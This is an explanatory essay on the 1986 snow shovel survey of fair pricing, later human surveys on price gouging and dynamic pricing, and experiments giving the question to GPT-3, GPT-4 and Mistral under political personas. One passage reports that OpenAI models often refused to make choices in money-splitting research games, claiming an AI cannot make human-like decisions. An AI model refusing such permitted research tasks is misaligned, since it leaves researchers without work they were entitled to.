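# Language models and human judgments about fair price increases

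## The snow shovel question and how it is put to a language model

The snow shovel question is a survey question about fair pricing from the mid-1980s. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports how residents of two Canadian cities answered it by telephone. The interviewer told them: "A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 ..." Respondents could rate the store's action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Of the 107 people who heard the question, 82% chose "unfair" or "very unfair".

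Since 2023, researchers have also put the question to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Asking a model costs almost nothing and takes seconds. The usefulness of the answer depends on how the researcher asked and what they wanted to find out.

### The 1986 survey

Kahneman was a psychologist, and Knetsch and Thaler were economists. Economic analysis normally treats a price rise during a shortage as expected and morally neutral. The three suspected that the public sees it as a moral matter, and that some firms therefore hold their prices down when they could raise them. They wanted to find the standards that people apply to prices, rents and wages, and to work out how those standards would affect markets. They summarized the answers in a rule they call dual entitlement, under which a firm may pass on a higher cost but may not exploit a shortage.

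Respondents judged vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations. Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in the evening, speaking to equal numbers of women and men. Each interview lasted about ten minutes and included at most five questions about fairness.

Many of the vignettes came in pairs that differed in one detail. In one pair, a car dealer facing a shortage either starts to charge $200 above the list price or stops giving a $200 discount. Kahneman and colleagues never put both versions to the same person. Someone who hears both may notice the contrast and adjust the second answer to fit the first. With this design, each question has its own, fairly small, set of respondents, between 94 and 195 people for the vignettes in the paper. If the 107 people who heard the shovel question were a simple random sample,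 the usual margin of error around 82% would be about seven percentage points either way.

The paper groups the four answers into two, "acceptable" and "unfair", so it gives no separate figure for people who thought the price rise very unfair. This means there is no human figure to compare with a model's choice between "unfair" and "very unfair". The authors describe their approach as "purely descriptive". When they write that an action is fair, they mean that a substantial majority of the population they studied thinks so. The 82% shows what people in two cities thought at the time, and the authors do not offer it as proof that the store did wrong. In a footnote, they suggest that their general conclusion probably holds in other social and cultural groups, though the detailed rules may vary.

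### What the model receives

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the economist John Horton used several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and gave the shovel question to the most capable of them, text-davinci-003.

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. Horton's talk slides, *Large Language Models as Economic Agents*, give the example "I pledge allegiance to the flag of the", for which "United States" is a very probable continuation and "Chicken Sandwich" a very improbable one. The model learns these probabilities from an enormous amount of text. To produce a whole answer, it predicts one token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and predicts the next. Developers then usually train the model further. Human raters score its answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers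 score higher. A finished chatbot's reply to a moral question therefore depends partly on the text it learned from and partly on the raters' scores.

The text that the researcher sends is the prompt. It may include a persona, a description that tells the model whom to answer as. A complete prompt for the shovel question looks like this, with the right-hand column going to the model as one continuous text:

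| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Persona | You are a libertarian. |
| Usual price | A hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15. |
| Event | The morning after a large snowstorm, the store raises the price to $20. |
| Answers | Please rate this action as: 1) Completely Fair 2) Acceptable 3) Unfair 4) Very Unfair |

The last three rows follow the 1986 question, with numbers added to the answers. The first row is new, and its wording here is only an example. In *Reproducibility Report for Homo Silicus Study by John Horton (Work in progress)*, Park (2023) set out to repeat two of Horton's experiments. He noticed that Horton's 2023 paper did not give every prompt exactly and planned to write the missing wording himself.

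A short program can vary any of these parts. Horton used six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices ($16, $20, $40 and $100), and he had the store either "raise" the price or merely "change" it. This gives 48 prompts from one vignette, whereas the 1986 interviewers had a single version. Each prompt is a separate request, and the model doesn't see the others when it answers. One model can therefore answer both questions in a contrasting pair, which Kahneman and colleagues had to put to two separate groups of people.

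The researcher also chooses a temperature, the setting that controls how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Higher settings make the choice more random. In the standard method, if an answer has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model gives "Unfair" a probability of 0.7 and "Acceptable" 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 0.84 to 0.16, and at temperature 2 about 0.60 to 0.40. At zero, every answer is "Unfair". Readers therefore need to know the temperature to interpret a report that a model answered "Unfair" in 100% of runs, because at zero that figure shows only which answer was most probable, not by how much.

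The model itself may also change, because it usually runs on its developer's computers and the developer may alter it without telling users. Park expected the version of GPT-3 he could access in late 2023 to differ in some way from the one Horton had used a few months before. Horton concedes that a developer has no duty to keep an old model available, and adds that nobody can recall the same human subjects for a second experiment either. But a survey researcher can at least draw a new sample from a population she can describe.

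### One hundred answers from one model

Horton later rewrote the paper with Filippas and Manning. A version, *Large language models as economic agents* (Filippas, Horton and Manning, 2024), appeared in the proceedings of a computing conference. They last updated the paper in February 2026, and an economics journal has asked them to revise and resubmit it. In the new shovel experiment, they used GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, at temperature 1. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 pairings of six personas with four prices, for a total of 2,400 answers.

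A sample of 100 such answers measures something different from the survey of 107 Canadians, although the two are similar in size. The standard error of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of independent respondents. Surveying more people drawn from a city brings the estimate closer to the share in that city, while running one prompt more times brings it closer to the probability that this model, at this temperature, gives that answer. Ten thousand runs would fix that probability to within about one percentage point but would add no information about people in Toronto.

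Horton acknowledged this problem in 2023, writing that with one model "it would seem that N=1 no matter what". He replied that a model has no fixed character, so a researcher can use personas to obtain many different respondents from it. He compares this to a common practice in experimental economics, where the experimenter gives a participant a card stating what it costs her to produce a good, and she plays the game as if that were true. In the later version, he and his co-authors add that temperature and using several models also produce variation.

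The reply works for comparisons between personas, such as whether a libertarian persona is more tolerant of the price rise than a socialist one, just as the cost cards work for comparisons. The reply does not work for an overall percentage, because the share of "unfair" answers across all personas depends on how many answers the researcher chooses to collect from each. To compare the model with the 82%, Horton had to bring in an outside figure, the 37% of Americans who called themselves moderate in 2021. He also assumed that the 1986 respondents were nationally representative, remarking that the original paper gave few details of the sample, but its first footnote describes them as residents of Toronto and Vancouver.

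Could the runs of a single prompt mirror the spread of human opinion without any persona? Horton gives a reason to think that they might. A model does not average the text it learned from. If the training text held millions of random numbers between 0 and 1, the model would return numbers from the whole range and would not settle on 0.5. By the same logic, a model trained on people who disagree about prices might disagree with itself in similar proportions. Even so, the proportions would be those of people who write in public, a group that Horton himself calls highly selected. And his own 2023 results from a different experiment give little encouragement. In games where one player chooses how to split money with another, people varied in their choices, while the models showed no such natural variation until he gave them different preferences. (A low temperature could produce the same uniformity,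 so this is weak evidence about models in general.)

### Two reasons for asking

Horton wants to learn about people. Economists have long reasoned with *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues goals rationally. They give this person a budget, some information and some preferences, and deduce what the person would do. Horton proposes using a language model in the same way and calls it *Homo silicus*, after the silicon in computer chips. He expects the results to resemble human behaviour because developers build the models to respond realistically, and because the training text is full of people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise.

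On this view, the model is a cheap way to try things out. All the experiments in the 2023 paper cost about $50. A researcher might run a survey on the model first, find that one wording matters and another does not, and then pay to survey people with the version worth testing. Horton says that findings about human behaviour still need confirmation from humans, and the 2026 version calls the simulations a "navigation aid". Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) took up the approach on a larger scale in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, rerunning 156 psychology experiments from leading journals on three models.

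Other researchers study the model itself. They ask what it can do, which judgments it produces without an assigned persona, and what causes those judgments. *Running cognitive evaluations* (2023), for example, discusses how to test language models on common sense, grammar and the understanding of other minds, and gives ten pieces of advice for avoiding misleading results. Horton finds such research "fascinating" but distinguishes it from his own, which he describes as "an indirect way to study humans".

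The same output can mean different things under the two purposes. If a model given the libertarian persona calls the $20 shovel acceptable, a researcher using it as a stand-in for people will ask whether real libertarians agree. A researcher studying the model itself learns that one sentence can change its answer, but not what it would have answered without that sentence.

Refusals are another example. When Park repeated the money-splitting games, the OpenAI models often declined to choose, on the grounds that an AI cannot make human-like decisions. Researchers using the models to simulate people would treat these refusals as missing data, while those studying the models themselves would treat them as a result. Park presumes the refusals come from OpenAI's safety work.

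The biggest difference is how much memorization matters. A model's training text may well include the 1986 paper or a textbook account of it. Horton and his co-authors argue that this need not hurt a simulation, since a model that has learned from sound social science may predict people better, provided it can apply what it learned to new cases. But it is a problem for someone testing whether the model can tell a fair price from an unfair one, because a model that had only memorized the published result would give the same answer.

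Many discussions of these experiments confuse using a model to study people with studying the model itself. Horton and his co-authors claim that models can help economists explore human behaviour, not that a model which answers "unfair" has a sense of fairness. Readers who conclude that it has or lacks one need separate support for that inference, because the data were collected for a different purpose.

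Both purposes require a fuller account of human judgments, since one vignette cannot show which feature of the price rise people object to. Researchers who want to use the model as a stand-in for people also need to decide how to measure agreement, and to check whether it survives a change in the wording, the order of the answers or the persona. Those studying the model itself need to find out whether its answer comes from a rule about prices or from a memorized finding. This matters for assessing moral competence, which means giving acceptable answers because of the considerations that make them right. The model's conduct matters too, because a model that calls the hardware store's price rise unfair in a survey might still charge $20 when it sets the price.

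## What people count as a fair or unfair price increase

Kahneman and colleagues asked people about the prices of groceries, cars and snow shovels, and about rents and wages. Most of the answers fit dual entitlement, the rule that a firm may pass on a higher cost but may not exploit a shortage. Some answers changed with the wording even when the sums of money stayed the same. A later American survey repeated the snow shovel question and found much less disapproval of the price increase.

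### The rule of dual entitlement

The rule depends on the reference transaction, which is the past price, wage or rent that both sides treat as normal. For a regular customer or a sitting tenant, this is usually the most recent price or rent, unless the firm made clear that it was temporary. A new employee has no past wage at the firm, so the reference is the going market wage. Kahneman and colleagues stress that people accept the reference terms because they are normal, whether or not they are just. A practice that people resent at first, such as charging more than the list price for a popular car, can spread until people treat it as normal.

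Under dual entitlement, customers, tenants and employees have a right to the reference terms, and the firm has a right to the profit it made on those terms. The firm may not increase its profit by imposing worse terms on the other side. But if something threatens its usual profit, it may change the terms to protect that profit, even if the other side then bears the whole loss.

For a single product, let *p*₀ be the reference price and *c*₀ the firm's cost at that time, and let *p* and *c* be the new price and cost. The customer loses *p* − *p*₀, and the firm's profit on each sale changes by (*p* − *c*) − (*p*₀ − *c*₀). Under the rule, a price rise is fair if the firm's profit does not go up, which means that *p* − *p*₀ is no greater than *c* − *c*₀. The hardware store raised its price by $5 while its costs stayed the same, so it gained $5 on each shovel and the customer lost $5. If the wholesale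 price had also risen by $5, the store would have gained nothing, and $20 would have been a fair price.

This account predicts that people will consider it fair for a firm to raise its price by the full amount of a cost increase. If costs stay the same, they will consider any price increase unfair, however scarce the product is. If costs fall, they will consider it fair for the firm to leave its price alone, because the customer still pays the reference price and so loses nothing.

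The last prediction separates dual entitlement from cost-plus pricing, under which a fair price is always the cost plus a fixed margin. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) report that they had wrongly expected the public to favour cost-plus pricing. They described a monopolist who sells tables for $150 and whose cost per table falls by $20. About half of the respondents said the monopolist could keep the whole saving, and fewer than a third said the price had to fall by $20. In a similar question in the main survey, a factory saved $20 on a $200 table and kept its price the same, which 53% of 100 people found acceptable. Dual entitlement predicts the answer of this narrow majority, but many people evidently expect a firm to share its savings.

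### Who gains and who pays

The clearest test of the rule is a vignette about lettuce. A transport mix-up has caused a local shortage and raised the wholesale price by 30 cents a head. A grocer who has paid the higher price charges customers 30 cents more. Of 101 people, 79% found this acceptable. Customers also pay more when a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, and both goods are scarce, but only the grocer's costs have risen.

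A vignette about apples supports this reading. Red Delicious apples have run out everywhere in town, but every shop has plenty of other apples. One grocer receives a shipment of Red Delicious at the usual wholesale cost and charges 25% more than usual for them. Of 102 people, 63% called this unfair. Nobody needs a Red Delicious apple the way a household may need a shovel after a storm, so the objection to profiting from a shortage is not limited to emergencies. The smaller majority may mean that need still makes some difference.

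Two questions about rent show that the rule is not about helping people in need. In one, a landlord raises the rent to cover a substantial increase in costs, and a tenant on a fixed income will have to move out, but 75% of 151 people found the increase acceptable. In the other, a landlord learns that the tenant has taken a job close to the house and is unlikely to leave, so the landlord raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Nothing suggests that this tenant is poor, but 91% of 157 people called the increase unfair, making it one of the most unpopular actions in the survey.

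Respondents also tied costs to particular goods. In one scenario, a grocery store has several months' supply of peanut butter, hears that the wholesale price has gone up, and immediately raises the price of the jars it already has. Of 147 people, 79% thought this unfair. Respondents seem to have counted what the store had actually paid for those jars, which had not changed, though an economist might point out that the store will have to pay the new price to replace each one.

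The same reasoning applies to wages. When a profitable company cut its workers' pay by 5% because unemployment was high and replacements were cheap, 77% of 195 people called the cut unfair. When the company was losing money, only 32% of another 195 did. In another pair of scenarios, a photocopying shop pays its one employee $9 an hour while similar shops have started hiring at $7. Cutting the employee's pay to $7 was unfair according to 83% of 98 people. If the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7, only 27% of 125 people called that unfair, because the replacement never earned $9 at the shop and has no claim to it.

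People seem to object more to a seller profiting from a high price than to the high price itself. Kahneman and colleagues described a store that has been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls, finds one in the storeroom a week before Christmas and auctions it to the highest bidder. Of 101 people, 74% called this unfair. When the description added that the money would go to UNICEF, the United Nations children's charity, the share fell to 21%. The winning bidder pays just as much in either case, so most of the objection must have been to the store's profit.

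Some people also object to auctions themselves. In *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, Kahneman and colleagues asked 191 people in the Vancouver area to rank three ways of distributing scarce football tickets by fairness. Of these, 68% ranked a queue as the fairest, 28% a lottery and 4% an auction. Economists would normally rank the three in the opposite order for efficiency, because an auction gives the tickets to those who will pay the most and a queue wastes time.

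Under the rule, no price rise is too small to matter, and a result from 1986 fits this. Of 101 people, 76% thought it unfair for a grocery chain to charge 5% more in the one town where it had no competitors, although its costs there were the same. The share did not change significantly when the difference was 10% or 15%.

### When only the description changes

The cases compared above differ in facts that matter under the rule. Kahneman and colleagues also found framing effects, in which people judge the same facts differently when the description changes. Three pairs of vignettes show these effects.

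In one pair of scenarios, a car dealer either adds $200 to the list price or ends a $200 discount. Either way, buyers pay $200 more than before and the dealer makes $200 more on each car. The surcharge seemed unfair to 71% of 130 people, while ending the discount seemed unfair to 42% of 123.

Another pair of scenarios compares a wage cut with a raise that is smaller than inflation. In the first, a company making a small profit in a town with high unemployment and no inflation cuts wages by 7%, and 62% of 125 people called this unfair. In the second, inflation is 12% and the company raises wages by 5%, and only 22% of 129 people called this unfair. The workers lose almost the same amount in both versions, because after a year of 12% inflation, wages that are 5% higher buy about 6% less than before (1.05 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 0.94). Economists call this money illusion, which means that people pay more attention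 to the number on the pay slip than to what the money buys.

The remaining pair compares a pay cut with a lost bonus. Of 100 people, 61% thought it unfair for a small company whose business had stopped growing to cut wages by 10%. Only 20% of 98 people thought it unfair for the company to cancel a regular 10% bonus instead.

Kahneman and colleagues explain these results by how people choose a reference point. Losing something they already have bothers people more than missing out on something extra. A price above the list price is clearly a loss. When a discount ends, people who take the discounted price as their reference see a loss, while those who take the list price see only the end of a bonus.

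Framing therefore affects fairness judgments by changing which reference transaction people use. Dual entitlement determines whether a change is fair once the reference is settled, but often not which reference people will use. The car dealer question is a poor test of the rule because either answer is compatible with it. The lettuce question is a better test because the old price and the new cost are both clear. The framing results also don't show that any one person was inconsistent, since nobody heard both versions.

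### Why the shovel question is not enough

The table shows how two hypothetical respondents would answer six of the survey's vignettes, and what share of the 1986 respondents said "unfair". The first hypothetical respondent follows dual entitlement. The second dislikes paying more and calls every price rise unfair, whatever the reason.

| Vignette | Follows dual entitlement | Dislikes every price rise | Said "unfair" in 1986 |
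|---|---|---|---|
| Store raises the price of shovels after a snowstorm | Unfair | Unfair | 82% |
| Store raises the price of peanut butter it already has | Unfair | Unfair | 79% |
| Grocer passes on a higher wholesale price for lettuce | Acceptable | Unfair | 21% |
| Landlord passes on higher costs to a tenant | Acceptable | Unfair | 25% |
| Dealer ends a $200 discount during a shortage | Depends on the reference price | Unfair | 42% |
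| Factory keeps its price when its costs fall | Acceptable | Acceptable | 47% |

The two give the same answer about the shovels and different answers about the lettuce. If Kahneman and colleagues had asked only about shovels, the 82% could equally have meant that Canadians dislike any price rise. The lettuce and rent questions rule that out for most respondents. If a language model answers "unfair" to the shovel question, the same two explanations are possible, so a researcher would also need to ask it about the lettuce.

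### A rival account based on markups

Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2020), in *Pricing under Fairness Concerns*, explain the same reactions differently. In their theory, people object to high markups. The markup is the price divided by the marginal cost, the firm's cost of supplying one more unit. Customers rarely know this cost, so they estimate it from the price. The theory assumes they adjust their estimate too little when the price changes. If a price goes up because costs have gone up, customers wrongly attribute part of the increase to a higher markup.

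Suppose a product costs the firm $10 and sells for $20, and customers know this. The markup, or price divided by cost, is 2. If the cost rises to $12 and the firm raises the price to $24, the markup is still 2. A customer who reasoned perfectly would infer the new cost from the new price and see that the markup had not changed. A customer who adjusts only halfway would put the cost at $11 and the markup at about 2.2, and think the firm had become greedier. In the theory, this customer enjoys the product less and buys less of it. A firm that expects this reaction raises its price by a smaller percentage than its costs have risen. The economists developed the theory to explain why prices often respond only partly to changes in costs.

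The two accounts give the same result for shovels and lettuce. The storm doesn't change the store's costs, so charging $20 raises both its profit and its markup. The lettuce grocer discloses a cost increase and adds exactly that amount to the price, so his profit per head stays the same and his markup falls slightly.

The two theories differ on the $24 price. The firm's profit on each sale has risen from $10 to $12, so under dual entitlement it could fairly charge only $22, whereas a customer who cared about the markup and knew the true cost would accept $24. The theories also differ on markups that have always been high. Kahneman and colleagues limited their rule to cases where nobody questions the fairness of the old terms, but in the rival theory a high markup is unfair however long the firm has charged it. Eyster and colleagues point out that some old rules limited markups directly. Talmudic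 law, for instance, capped the markup on essential goods at 20% of production cost.

A fall in costs is the most useful test, because a firm that keeps its price the same then earns a higher markup without taking anything from the customer. Dual entitlement allows this, and the rival theory does not. The 47% who objected to the table factory in 1986 don't clearly support either theory. Eyster and colleagues cite two later studies that favour their own view. Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany (1991) told 189 American business students about a store that normally sells rugs at twice their cost. The cost of one rug rises from $100 to $120 and the store raises its price from $200 to $220, and then the cost falls back to $100. On a scale from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair), the students rated the store +2.3 if it went back to $200 and −0.4 if it stayed at $220. In a survey by Konow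 (2001), a factory that sold tables for $150 found materials that were $20 cheaper, and respondents put the new fair price at $138. These results suggest that people prefer a firm to share its savings, but they don't show that people condemn a firm that keeps them, since −0.4 is close to neutral.

The evidence for the assumption about hidden costs is less direct. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) asked 362 people in New Jersey to imagine that all incomes and prices had risen by about 25% in six months, and that a leather armchair they had planned to buy had gone from $400 to $500. The chair was as affordable as before, but 38% said they would now be less likely to buy it, and only 7% said more likely. Those who were less likely to buy may have thought the seller was taking a bigger markup. They may also have been reacting to the bigger number on the price tag, as in the 1986 question about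 wages and inflation, without thinking about the seller's costs.

### Other countries and a repeat of the shovel question

Several surveys since 1986 have found the same general pattern outside Canada. Eyster and colleagues summarize two of them. Frey and Pommerehne (1993) surveyed 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany, and Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) compared 391 people in Russia with 361 in the United States. In both surveys, people disliked price increases that raised the seller's markup, even though the Russian respondents had lived under central planning and had much less experience of markets. Gielissen, Dutilh and Graafland (2008) found that 307 Dutch respondents saw price increases as fair when costs had risen but not when demand had risen.

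Maxwell (1995) checked whether people object to the shovel price because it comes at a time of hardship. She asked 72 students at a Florida university about price rises after an ordinary increase in demand and after one caused by hardship. Hardship raised the share who thought the price rise unfair from 69% to 86%, but most students objected even without it.

In *Price Gouging in a Pandemic* (2021), law professors Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley repeated the shovel question. They surveyed 656 Americans in May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. They recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and tried to match the national population in age, gender and region. Sixty-five of the participants read the 1986 vignette with the same prices, and fewer than half of that group thought it unfair to raise the price from $15 to $20.

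A difference in design explains part of the fall from 82%. Each person in this group judged three versions in random order, in which the store kept the price at $15, raised it to $20, or raised it to $50. An increase to $20 looks modest to someone who has just read about an increase to $50. Among those who saw the $20 version before the $50 version, 62% called it unfair. This is the figure to compare with the 1986 result, because the 1986 respondents had not heard about a bigger increase either.

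The remaining gap of 20 percentage points is hard to interpret. If about half of the 65 saw the $20 version first, the margin of error around 62% is about 17 points either way. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be much smaller or larger than 20 points. The respondents also came from a different country and decade than those in 1986, and they had signed up to do tasks online. Buccafusco and colleagues suggest that online auctions and surge pricing for taxis may have made people more used to prices that move with demand, but they concede that the way they recruited respondents may have affected the result. There are therefore at least two human answers to the shovel question with which a language model's answer could be compared.

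Knowledge Problem's *Price Gouging, Ethics, Markets, and the Corrupting Influence of Econ 101* quotes a blog post in which a student recalls that the class split about 50–50 on the shovel question. The professor attributed the split to the number of business students in the room. One class is very weak evidence, but the anecdote also suggests that the answer may depend on who is asked.

### The size of the increase, politics and the seller's reason

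Most people in the American survey answered questions about hand sanitizer, which was scarce at the time. Buccafusco and colleagues asked 467 of them about a supermarket that raised the price of a bottle from $3 to either $4 or $10 after the first local case of Covid-19. The smaller increase seemed unfair to 43% and the larger one to 86%. Dual entitlement as stated in 1986 cannot explain this difference. The vignettes mention no increase in the supermarket's costs, so both price increases raise its profit and should be unfair. Many people apparently accept some extra profit in a shortage but object to too much. Answers to the 1986 question about the grocery chain showed no such effect, but that question compared only price differences of 5%, 10% and 15%.

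More conservative people were also less likely to call a price increase unfair. In the larger of the two experiments, each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale lowered the odds of a harsher rating by about 16%, so the odds for a very conservative person were about half those for a very liberal one. But both groups judged the large increase much more harshly than the small one.

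The supermarket's reason for the increase made a large difference. When a sign said that the extra profit would fund paid leave for workers affected by Covid-19, fewer than a fifth of respondents considered the increase to $4 unfair. Giving the doll money to UNICEF had a similar effect, and in both cases people cared about what the seller did with the money. Responses did not clearly differ between hand sanitizer and potato chips, which suggests that people were not applying a special rule for necessities.

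*Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2024) compared causes more directly. In November and December 2020, the researchers surveyed 904 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and 1,043 in Israel through a business news website and social media. Respondents judged price rises of about 30% for five goods, including face masks, chicken and Dijon mustard. For each good, the researchers randomly told them that demand had gone up, that lockdowns had reduced the supply, or nothing about the cause. The table shows the share of respondents who found the increase unfair or very unfair, across all five goods.

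| Country | Reduced supply | Higher demand | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 56% | 57% |
| Israel | 68% | 82% | 82% |

People in both countries were more tolerant of price increases caused by reduced supply, as dual entitlement predicts. But the difference is only 11 points in the United States and 15 in Israel, compared with 61 points between the shovel and lettuce questions of 1986. One likely reason is that a lockdown can reduce supply without raising a shop's costs. The grocer in 1986 had clearly paid 30 cents more, but a respondent in 2020 might have suspected a shop of using the shortage as an excuse. The pandemic may also have made people less forgiving. Snir and colleagues suggest that Israelis object to almost any increase because they already regard their country as expensive.

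People judged an unexplained increase almost the same as one due to higher demand. This fits the theory that customers are too slow to infer a cost increase from a higher price. It also fits dual entitlement, if people assume that a seller whose costs had risen would have said so. Either way, a vignette that doesn't explain the increase is not neutral, because respondents assume a reason and usually think worse of the seller.

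### Prices that change all the time

Airlines, hotels and online shops now change their prices constantly to match demand, a practice known as dynamic pricing. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, found that the Dutch public still objected to it, which suggests that people do not simply get used to whatever is normal. In November 2016 they asked a representative sample of 1,202 adults to rate 15 pricing practices on a seven-point scale. Each practice's net score was the percentage who chose one of the two most favourable ratings minus the percentage who chose one of the two least favourable.

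The example closest to the snow shovels was charging more for umbrellas when it rains. It scored −47 when the seller had plenty of umbrellas and −44 when they were almost sold out. Respondents rated the two cases almost the same, although economists see a good reason to raise the price in the second, because a higher price helps the last umbrellas go to the people who value them most. Raising air fares when a flight is nearly full scored −56, and charging more for holiday cottages in the school holidays scored −25, although both practices are decades old. These scores can't be compared with the 82% from 1986, because they leave out everyone who chose one of the three middle ratings.

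Dual entitlement has trouble explaining one result. A supermarket that charges more in a street with high rents, and less where rents are low, scored −48, about the same as the umbrella seller, even though the higher price reflects a real cost. In 1986, by contrast, 62% of respondents accepted that flats in one of two identical buildings could rent for more because its foundations had cost more. The rule covers a firm that protects its usual profit when costs change, and the Dutch vignette mentions no change. Shoppers who compare two branches of the same supermarket may also take the cheaper branch as their reference and see the other price as a loss. That explanation is plausible, but nobody predicted it, and such explanations are easy to find because many prices could serve as the reference.

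Wording mattered in the Netherlands, as it had in Canada. The only practices with clearly positive scores were discounts for students (+27), for buying five bottles of soft drink (+17) and for holders of a supermarket loyalty card (+32). But in an earlier survey of 1,233 people, about 65% objected when the question described online shops giving personal discounts, compared with more than 80% when it described them charging different customers different prices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) suggest in *Personalised Pricing* that many people realize that missing a discount is much like paying extra.

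## What the shovel experiments with language models found

Three studies have tested how language models answer the snow shovel question when the prompt assigns them a political persona. Horton published the first in January 2023, using GPT-3. Park tried to reproduce it that October with GPT-3, GPT-4 and Mistral, an open-source model. Horton, Filippas and Manning then ran a larger version on GPT-4, which appears in the February 2026 update of Horton's paper. In all three studies, the OpenAI models' answers were generally more critical of the price increase under left-wing personas than under right-wing ones. The two Horton papers report different results for the conservative persona. The models' answers can be checked against only one number from the 1986 survey.

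### GPT-3 in January 2023

Horton wanted to know whether people's politics affect their answers and whether a bigger price increase seems worse, neither of which he could learn from the 1986 survey. He had once surveyed online workers about Uber's surge pricing and found that their attitudes changed easily depending on how it was described. His six personas were a socialist, a leftist, a liberal, a moderate, a conservative and a libertarian, and each judged all four new prices, from $16 to $100.

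Only the moderate and libertarian personas accepted the original increase to $20. They also accepted $16. At $40 every persona objected, and at $100 the liberal persona's answer went from "Unfair" to "Very Unfair". The socialist and leftist personas objected even to the $1 increase. Changing "raises the price" to "changes the price" made a difference in only one case. (Horton's introduction describes the largest increases as earning "approbation" even from libertarians, but his results show that he meant the opposite.)

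The talk slides by Filippas and colleagues list the judgments "Acceptable", "Unfair" and "Very Unfair" in the GPT-3 results. Apparently the model never chose "Completely Fair", even when it was given a libertarian persona and a price increase of one dollar. Horton's text gives one judgment for each persona and price and does not state the temperature, so readers cannot tell how likely the model was to answer differently.

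Surprisingly, the conservative persona objected to all four prices, including $16, which put it closer to the socialists than to the moderates. Horton suggested that the model may have responded to a nonpolitical meaning of "conservative", such as "cautious", or that real conservatives may differ from libertarians about prices in the same way. He proposed studying that difference further, as an example of how a cheap simulation could lead to new research.

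Horton compared these answers with the 82% who objected in 1986 by using the share of Americans who called themselves moderate, which was 37%. If all of them accept the $20 price, at most 63% of the population can object. The libertarian persona also accepted it, so any libertarians outside the 37% would lower the figure further. The model's estimate is at least 19 percentage points below the human one. The 1986 survey's margin of error, about seven points, is too small to explain the gap.

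The result also depends on how much weight each persona gets. Four of the six personas objected to $20, so weighting them equally would put the share objecting at 67%. The experiment gives no reason to prefer equal weights to Horton's, and he had no 1980s poll of Toronto and Vancouver on which to base the weights.

Horton thought that inflation might explain part of the gap, because $20 no longer seems much for a shovel. He found that the top listed shovel on Amazon in December 2022 cost $37.61. But his own results count against this explanation, because every persona called a price of $40 unfair, although it was only about 6% above the Amazon price. If the responses had been based on 2022 prices, $40 should have seemed fairly normal too. A simpler explanation is that the personas compared the new price with the $15 in the vignette, as the 1986 respondents seem to have done.

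A different human benchmark would change the conclusion. The 62% from the American survey of May 2020 is only one percentage point below Horton's upper limit of 63%. This closeness means little, because the American sample was very small and Horton's figure is an upper limit that he derived from a poll about something else.

### Park's unfinished reproduction

Park, a Stanford researcher who builds simulated people from language models, mainly wanted to know whether Horton's results would hold for other models. He planned to use the same version of GPT-3 as Horton, then repeat the experiment on GPT-4 and Mistral.

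GPT-3 and GPT-4 both showed the general trends that Horton had reported. Mistral called most of the price increases unfair, whichever persona Park assigned. Its choices in the money-splitting games also hardly changed when Park told it to care about fairness or about the total payoff. Park concluded that Mistral had missed what the personas were meant to convey. The older and smaller GPT-3 models that Horton tried in those games nearly always chose the first option, whatever he told them to care about. He did not report shovel results for them.

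Mistral's failure shows that the 1986 figure is a limited test of a language model. A model that calls the $20 shovel unfair under every persona always agrees with the majority of Canadians. On this one question, it would look more human than GPT-3, whose answers varied with the persona and were further from 82%.

"The same trends" is also a loose standard. Park had set a stricter one, the share of the six personas that gave the same answer as in Horton's study, but the text of his results does not report that share and compares the two sets of results in general terms instead. He summarized Horton's finding as liberals objecting while more conservative respondents were neutral or accepting. This leaves out Horton's conservative persona, which objected to everything. Park's report therefore supports the broad contrast between left and right but does not show whether the odd result for conservatives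 recurred.

Park also compared a model with a particular person, which neither Horton paper did with the shovel question. He gave GPT-4 information about himself from an interview transcript, answered the study's questions himself, and checked whether this "generative Joon" could predict his answers. The predictions were generally accurate, though sometimes wrong about how strongly he felt. This is very weak evidence because it comes from one person, who designed both the test and the model's description of him. Still, the method provides a human answer to compare with each model answer, which the 1986 survey cannot do for a persona.

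### GPT-4 in the 2026 paper

Horton and his co-authors collected 2,400 answers from GPT-4 by running each combination of the same six personas and four prices 100 times at temperature 1. They say they "recapitulate" the 1986 study and avoid the word "replicate", because they want to see how a simulation behaves when the human answer is already known.

They also published their code, so anyone can rerun the experiment on another model. The paper discloses that all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, the company that makes the software, and that Horton is an economic advisor to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

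The left-leaning personas called the increase to $20 unfair or very unfair every time. The conservative and libertarian personas were more accepting, and larger increases generally drew harsher ratings. In about half of the 24 combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer in all 100 runs. Because the runs were not at temperature zero, this result limits how probable the other answers could have been. If another answer had a probability of 3%, the chance of never seeing it in 100 independent runs would be only about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). GPT-4 therefore almost certainly gave every other answer in those combinations a probability of about 3% or less.

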